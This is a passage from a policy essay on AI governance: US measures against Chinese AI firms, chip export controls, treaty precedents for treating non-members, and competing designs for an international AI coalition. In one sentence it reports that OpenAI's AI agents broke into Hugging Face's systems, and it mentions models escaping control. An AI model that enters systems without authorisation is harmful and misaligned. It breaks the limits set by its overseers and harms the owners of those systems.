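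The order is more about risk than past conduct. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) summarises the department's reasons: DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to it; its app may track users; and its models may contain malware. The department also cites forensic analyses that found security and privacy flaws, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. This evidence is better than the advisory's because independent researchers can examine the app themselves, although the malware is still only suspected.

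The reasons for the order don't quite fit its scope. Chinese law applies to Moonshot and Alibaba as much as to DeepSeek, so if the law is the problem, the order covers too few companies. If the problem is a badly secured app, DeepSeek could fix it, and the department should check other apps for the same flaws. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. The order also bans tools that an American company has built on DeepSeek's model and runs on its own servers, even though users' prompts don't have to reach China. Hidden flaws in the model are the main remaining justification for banning these tools.

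But a government should have more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to punish a company. South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 over similar concerns. The United States has not reserved the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act for Chinese companies. The first public order under the act, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss software company (Inside Government Contracts, *First order issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

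ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies can ask for exceptions and that the secretary of homeland security must review the order every year. The law gives a named company such as DeepSeek 60 days from notification to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn an order. If the department notified DeepSeek in July, that deadline passed before the public knew about the order.

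The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders against DeepSeek without detailing their reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Such orders would be much harder to answer than ones with detailed reasons.

### The sanctions over Google's secrets

On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies over the theft of AI trade secrets from Google. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole more than 2,000 pages while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage counts, a decision the Justice Department is appealing, and sentenced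 Ding to a year in prison for the theft.

The evidence against Ding's own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, is strong, because a jury heard both sides and convicted its founder. The evidence against the other four companies, MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates, is much weaker. The State Department says that MiraclePlus, which funds and trains start-ups, bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The department could settle the dispute about the investment by publishing a contract or a bank record.

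The sanctions rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which names no country but applies only to foreigners. Its sponsor's press statement shows that China was a primary target, according to Mondaq's *New Sanctions Authority For Theft Of U.S. Trade Secrets By Foreign Persons*. But National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) reports that the US government has used the act only twice, and that the first targets were a Russian broker of hacking tools, its owner and a company in the United Arab Emirates. The standard of proof is a bigger worry. Mondaq's *Potential Sanctions For Alleged Intellectual Property Theft On The Horizon?* notes that the president has to describe the theft to Congress but has no explicit duty to submit evidence.

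In an earlier theft from Google, Anthony Levandowski, an American engineer, took thousands of files from its self-driving car project and founded a company that Uber bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Ding's sentence was no harsher than Levandowski's. The companies that had backed the two men fared very differently, because Uber could defend itself before a judge, whereas MiraclePlus learned of its penalty after the government had decided on it.

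American officials could reply that Waymo was able to sue Uber, but that an American judgment would be hard to enforce against a company in China. This justifies a special penalty for foreign companies, but not penalising them on weaker proof. MiraclePlus could sue in the United States, as Xiaomi did, but says it is trying to get the sanctions lifted through "candid communication".

### China's reply and its own penalties

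On 21 October, China's commerce ministry called the American actions against Chinese AI companies "discriminatory restrictive measures" and accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. In July, it had called threats of sanctions over distillation a double standard. It says China's progress comes from long-term research, not from stolen secrets.

The American security argument is that data from government users could become intelligence for a rival state, and that distillation is a threat too. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The guardrails he mentioned were meant to keep answers "ideologically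 neutral and truth-seeking", which has little to do with national security. A distilled model that would help someone make a pathogen would be a much better reason for concern, whichever country it came from.

The ministry's complaint is most convincing about distillation, because of xAI, and least convincing about Zhisuan. It would also be more convincing if China explained its own penalties better. After the Pentagon's June list, China banned exports of goods with possible military uses to ten American companies, NPR reports. It also barred government bodies from buying from 46 American companies, without giving a reason.

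On 26 October the ministry published draft rules that would let it restrict trade, investment and travel by foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets and threaten national interests, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Like the American law, the rules would apply only to foreigners, but they do say how a company could get its penalty lifted, for example by ending the infringement or paying compensation.

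### Does selective enforcement excuse the accused?

The usual answer to a complaint of selectivity is that the accused may still be guilty. A speeding driver can't escape a fine by pointing out that other cars were going faster. If Moonshot used false accounts to copy Claude, nothing xAI did to OpenAI changes that. On this view, China's complaint gives the United States a reason to investigate xAI, but not to drop the case against Moonshot.

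This argument holds only if someone has already proved the offence. When the evidence is secret, outsiders have to rely on the accuser's good faith, which they have reason to doubt if it accuses only rivals. Selective penalties also distort competition. If two developers break the same rule and only one loses its customers, the other may end up better off than if both had obeyed.

Enforcement can also be so one-sided that people are in effect punished for belonging to a particular group. In the 1880s San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building, supposedly because of the risk of fire. The city refused permits to about 200 Chinese applicants but let about 80 people who were not Chinese run the same kind of business. Yick Wo, a Chinese laundryman, was jailed for carrying on without a permit. In 1886 the US Supreme Court freed him because the city had applied the rule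 on the basis of nationality, even though he had plainly broken it. Defendants have rarely won on this ground since, because they have to show that prosecutors spared other people in a similar position, and most of the evidence is in the prosecutors' own files.

One admission about xAI is far weaker evidence than the record in San Francisco. An AI treaty could make cases easier to compare by requiring its inspectorate to publish every case it opens or closes, with its reasons. With so few frontier developers, counting penalties by country would prove very little, so the reasons for closing a case would be the best evidence of whether the inspectorate had treated similar cases alike.

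## How outsiders are treated

A state that never joined a treaty can't break it, so penalties for breach don't apply to it. If that state has a frontier developer, its absence still matters to everyone else. Members of other regimes have dealt with non-members in two main ways. They apply their own standard to whatever comes in from outside, or they refuse to supply what non-members need.

### The same standard at the border

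MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires its members to give ships from non-party states "no more favourable treatment" than ships from member states. Without that clause, an owner could avoid the rules by registering a ship in a country that had not joined. A ship from a non-party state has no certificate under the treaty, so port inspectors have to examine it more closely. If it meets the standard, it can trade even though its government has not joined the treaty.

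The United States is sometimes the outsider, as with the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which it has not ratified. The convention sets minimum working conditions for ships' crews and contains a similar clause. The US Coast Guard checks American ships at their owners' request and issues statements that they comply voluntarily, to spare them long inspections abroad. American shipowners can therefore satisfy the convention even though the Senate has not approved it.

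The Montreal Protocol put more pressure on outsiders. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, and they later restricted imports of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out lost both suppliers and customers. But Article 4 let members exempt a non-party that kept to the protocol's limits and supplied data to prove it, so a country could avoid the restrictions by controlling CFCs without joining. Members exempted Colombia in 1992, a year before it joined.

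The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but not on a clean circuit board. AI raises the same difficulty, since nothing in a finished car shows which model helped design it.

An AI treaty could easily apply the shipping rule to models. A developer from a non-party state could sell access to its model in member countries once the model had passed the same test as those of members' own developers. If the United States stayed out, OpenAI would face the same test in Germany as Mistral, and so would Moonshot if China stayed out. Any group of countries with a large enough market could do this, even if none of them makes chips.

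A border test works less well for models than for ships, because a ship has to enter port to trade, whereas a model can do harm in a country that never let it in. AI agents can get into systems without being given access, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face's. A border test can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it doesn't stop a foreign developer from training one, losing control of it or publishing its weights. To prevent that, members would need some influence over what the developer can build.

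### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974, India, which was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

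The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines list the equipment and materials that members should export only with safeguards such as IAEA inspections. Since 1992, a buyer other than the five nuclear-weapon states has generally had to accept inspections on all its nuclear material, including what it produced itself. If one member refuses a sale, the others are not supposed to make it. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

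India could not accept inspections of all its nuclear material without giving up its weapons. Its exclusion from nuclear trade led to a uranium shortage, which by 2008 had reduced the output of its reactors to about half their capacity. The exclusion didn't stop the weapons programme, because India learned to build its own reactors and heavy-water plants.

In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group made an exception for India by name. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, open the civilian sites to the IAEA and continue its moratorium on testing, but it kept its weapons. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and didn't get it. India's much better export record was a relevant difference, since A. Q. Khan's network had sold Pakistani technology abroad. But the group set no criteria that Pakistan could meet later, so the exception also looked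 like a favour to a country that Washington wanted as a partner.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. Every member must agree to admit a new one, and China has blocked the application, arguing that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could meet this seemingly neutral criterion only by giving up its nuclear weapons. The group hasn't always insisted on it, since France was a founding member and didn't join the treaty until 1992. China's use of its veto to keep out a rival makes its complaints about exclusive "small circles" less convincing.

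### American controls on AI chips

The United States can run a supplier regime for AI chips largely on its own, because an American company, Nvidia, designs most of them and making them depends on American technology. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most advanced chips, and the tools for making them, to China. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell below the limits. A year later the department tightened the limits and extended the licence requirement to many other countries, mainly to prevent resale. By autumn 2026 exporters needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company whose ultimate parent was based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operated.

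The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have covered the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | A national cap for most purchases, worth about 50,000 chips up to 2027 |
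| Bottom | About two dozen countries, including China and Russia | Almost none |

Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that small orders, such as those from universities, would not have needed a licence. A country in the middle tier could double its cap by making a technology security agreement with Washington, but the rule set no clear test for reaching the top tier. It also put ten European Union members in the top tier and 17 in the middle, although they share a single market. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

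That December, Trump went further and approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a fairly powerful older chip, to selected Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and a 25 per cent duty, and that the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The reported terms covered who could buy the chips and what duty was owed, but not how safely the buyer developed AI.

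According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the current rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although the Commerce Department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It formally repeals the diffusion rule and is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't buy at home. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese customers. American authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

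A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count as one. If each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 750 of them would take five months to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies train modest models on rented chips but makes it very hard to train frontier models on them. It also exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

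The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences. It says they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Companies based in the United States are exempt in these five countries if they report every month (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Singaporean data centre may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can import without one. Washington can more easily punish an American company that lies, which justifies some difference. But a Singaporean company that filed the same reports and let American officials check its customers would present much the same risk.

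Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If diversion is the reason for the listing, this requirement should count in Malaysia's favour, and the United States should say what else Malaysia would have to do to be removed. Some friendly countries have a similar problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under another part of the rule, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption.

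The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but some restricted chips still get through. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and others built their latest models with the banned Blackwell chips. The controls have also given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, just as India had to build its own reactors. The bigger drawback for AI safety is that a Chinese developer can't earn access by behaving well. Moonshot would need the same licence even if it let foreign evaluators test every model.

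### Who may use American models

Limits on finished models affect far more people than limits on chips. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was based on nationality, so foreign users could do nothing to qualify for access. Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to check every customer's citizenship, which would explain why the models went offline altogether.

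In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary could use its access to help the Chinese military or to distil Claude. A company can escape the bar by changing its owner. But the bar excludes a Chinese-owned hospital in Singapore and not a company with a 45 per cent Chinese shareholder, who might have as much influence as a majority owner.

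Private companies are freer to choose their customers than treaty members should be to choose who joins. But when only a few companies sell the most capable models, their rules about who can buy them can work like export controls, except that rejected customers have no court to appeal to.

The November chip rule also removed the diffusion rule's control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight. The United States now has detailed standing rules for chips, but in June it restricted access to models through a sudden order to one company.

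### Three designs for an AI coalition

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that certifies countries against a common safety standard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Amodei called in June 2026 for a coalition of democracies. They would treat outsiders quite differently:

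| | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any country that regulates AI well enough | Any country, with the United States and China first | Democracies first, then others that meet their standards |
| Terms | Adopt and enforce the common standard, and perhaps restrict trade with uncertified countries | Train no model above 10^24 FLOP and keep AI chips at monitored sites | Coordinate safety rules, keep chips from adversaries, help with defence and reject AI-powered repression |
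| Who decides | A board that includes countries with and without frontier AI | The United States and China, each with a veto | Amodei names no body |
| How an excluded country gets in | Improve its laws and regulator, with help if it needs it | Accept the limits and inspections | Meet the coalition's standards, including those on repression |

#### Certifying countries

The certification scheme borrows from aviation audits and the money-laundering evaluations. To qualify, a country might have to license every developer that trains a model above 10^24 FLOP and every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A country too poor to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and others could join later.

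Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. The scheme could also make this refusal a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would lose its own certificate. This is a clever way to deal with a common weakness of treaties, which is that each government normally hopes another will take on the burden of punishing outsiders. The paper acknowledges that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

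The ban would be hard to apply, for the same reason the ozone treaty's members found in 1993. Checking which models a foreign supplier used to write its software or design its parts would be harder than looking for traces of a solvent. Limiting the ban to AI models and services would put less pressure on outsiders but be much more practical.

Certifying countries also repeats a mistake in the original American shrimp rule, which turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with approved devices. If an Indian company's model passed every test but India's regulator was too weak to qualify, members would still have to exclude the model. Trager and colleagues have a decent reason for judging governments, since international inspectors inside the leading laboratories could carry secrets to competitors. But the organisation could let a company from an uncertified country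 volunteer for direct inspection, as the revised shrimp guidelines did for individual boats.

Another problem is that certification would be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. China could adopt every standard and pass the evaluation, and the United States could still refuse to sell to it. The offer would be much more attractive if certification at least created a presumption that a country could buy chips for monitored data centres.

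#### A halt led by the United States and China

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could own or run large groups of AI chips. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. That threshold is about a forty-seventh of the computing power that triggers the new American rule on data centres. A ban on sales is plausible because the chip supply is so concentrated. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 per cent.

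If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would also let a member sabotage or bomb the facilities of any state trying to build superintelligence, including a state that never signed. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. The council would review the attack afterwards, but its decisions need consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself.

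The argument for such harsh treatment is that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If so, it makes no sense to let any country opt out. But the countries that would be bombed have to be persuaded of this. International law forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and most lawyers doubt that self-defence covers an attack on a threat that isn't imminent. A treaty between other states can't take that protection away from a non-party. A non-party threatened with force would therefore have a strong legal complaint, unlike India, whose complaint about the test-ban treaty was weak because the treaty gave it no duties.

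Smaller members would be little better off than outsiders. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed, and other members could only make recommendations. A surprise inspection would also need the council's consensus, so the United States and China, as council members, could each block one at home, but Brazil could not. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. None of the draft's 15 articles covers joining, even though the agreement aims to include nearly every country.

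Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is fairer to outsiders. It has a 15-member council, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members. A majority could order an inspection, and every member country would have a vote on the budget and overall policy. The two-country version has a small council so that the rules can be changed quickly. That speed is an advantage in regulating AI, but rules that two governments can rewrite without asking anyone else also give other countries a good reason to stay out.

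Taiwan makes most of the chips, but few states recognise it, so it needs its own arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors. The draft could extend this arrangement to other outsiders, so that a country that accepted the limits and inspections could keep its chips without accepting a council run by Washington and Beijing.

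#### A coalition of democracies

Amodei wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out to be great enough that most countries eventually join. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules, speed up approval of one another's medicines and defend each other against hostile AI.

The proposal is unclear about how the coalition would treat countries that are neither members nor enemies. In one passage the coalition withholds its chips and equipment from all non-members, and in another only from "adversaries". The difference could determine whether Indonesia or Kenya can build a data centre.

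The terms also combine obligations that a country might want to accept separately. India could probably agree to test frontier models, but it has avoided military alliances since independence and buys many of its weapons from Russia. Switzerland is neutral. If testing is bundled with mutual defence, both countries might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, and the coalition would lose them as safety partners.

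China could in principle join by meeting the standards, but one of them is to reject AI-powered repression. The present Chinese government would have to change how it rules to do that, so in practice the coalition is almost closed to China. Amodei would presumably see this as a strength, since he wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. But under this rule, his coalition would deny China chips even if every Chinese laboratory had passed the same safety tests as Anthropic.

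### Does a closed coalition make anyone safer?

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models but thinks his coalition would fail at both verification and legitimacy. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A weapon designed with AI, or a model that escapes control, can hurt people in any country.
2. Preventing this requires inspectors to see what happens wherever the risk is, including in rival countries.
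3. A coalition of friends gives its members a view mainly of one another.
4. Countries are also less likely to follow rules that they had no part in writing.
5. So the institutions need to include rivals and the countries most exposed to harm.

The objection about verification is strong against Amodei's design, because all the Chinese laboratories would be outside it. It is much weaker against the draft by Scher and colleagues, which includes the United States and China from the start. The objection about legitimacy applies to both, and probably more to the draft, since it would allow force against states that never agreed to its rules.

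Ryan proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, a central role for vulnerable countries in setting test standards, and a body with broad membership to certify the most dangerous systems. These would make the rules more legitimate, but inspectors still couldn't enter Anthropic or Moonshot unless the US and Chinese governments agreed, and the Trump administration has rejected global control of AI. Ryan accepts that verification is difficult and notes that the United States abandoned talks on inspections for biological weapons in 2001. He concludes that governments should start early, which is sensible, but that advice doesn't cover what to do if the talks fail again.

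China has a more direct reason to object to blocs, since it is the country they would leave out. Its best argument is that a coalition's safety rules are hard to trust when the coalition has a second purpose. Amodei credits American chip controls with much of the American lead in AI and wants to tighten them. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a safety standard from the same coalition is also meant to preserve that lead. The official would also have reason to suspect inspectors from countries trying to hold back Chinese AI of spying.

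Defenders of clubs usually reply that waiting for everyone to agree leaves the danger unchecked. Trager and colleagues accept that clubs undermine legitimacy, but they think a small group may be the only way to start soon. They add that such a group could make wider negotiations easier, because other countries would know it will go ahead without them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven countries, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone took more than two decades to reach every UN member. Frontier models are improving too fast for governments to wait that long.

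This is a good argument for starting without China, but a poor one for keeping China out later or for making it change its political system before it can join a testing scheme. If the United States and its allies tested only their own models, they would cover most frontier models, and they could leave the scheme open to any country that accepted the same tests and inspectors.

Amodei could answer that a repressive government becomes more dangerous as its AI improves, however well its laboratories test their models. He may be right, and this could justify refusing to sell it chips. But a Chinese model that foreign inspectors have tested is still safer for everyone than one nobody outside China has seen, so countries can refuse to sell China chips and still let it join the inspections.

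Western governments kept export controls separate from arms control during the Cold War. As Scher and colleagues mention, a committee called CoCom restricted sales of semiconductors and other sensitive technology to the Communist countries. These restrictions were still in place in 1988, when a new arms treaty allowed American inspectors to monitor a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors to monitor a plant in Utah. The Soviet Union accepted the inspections because they were reciprocal, even though it still couldn't buy the most advanced American computers.
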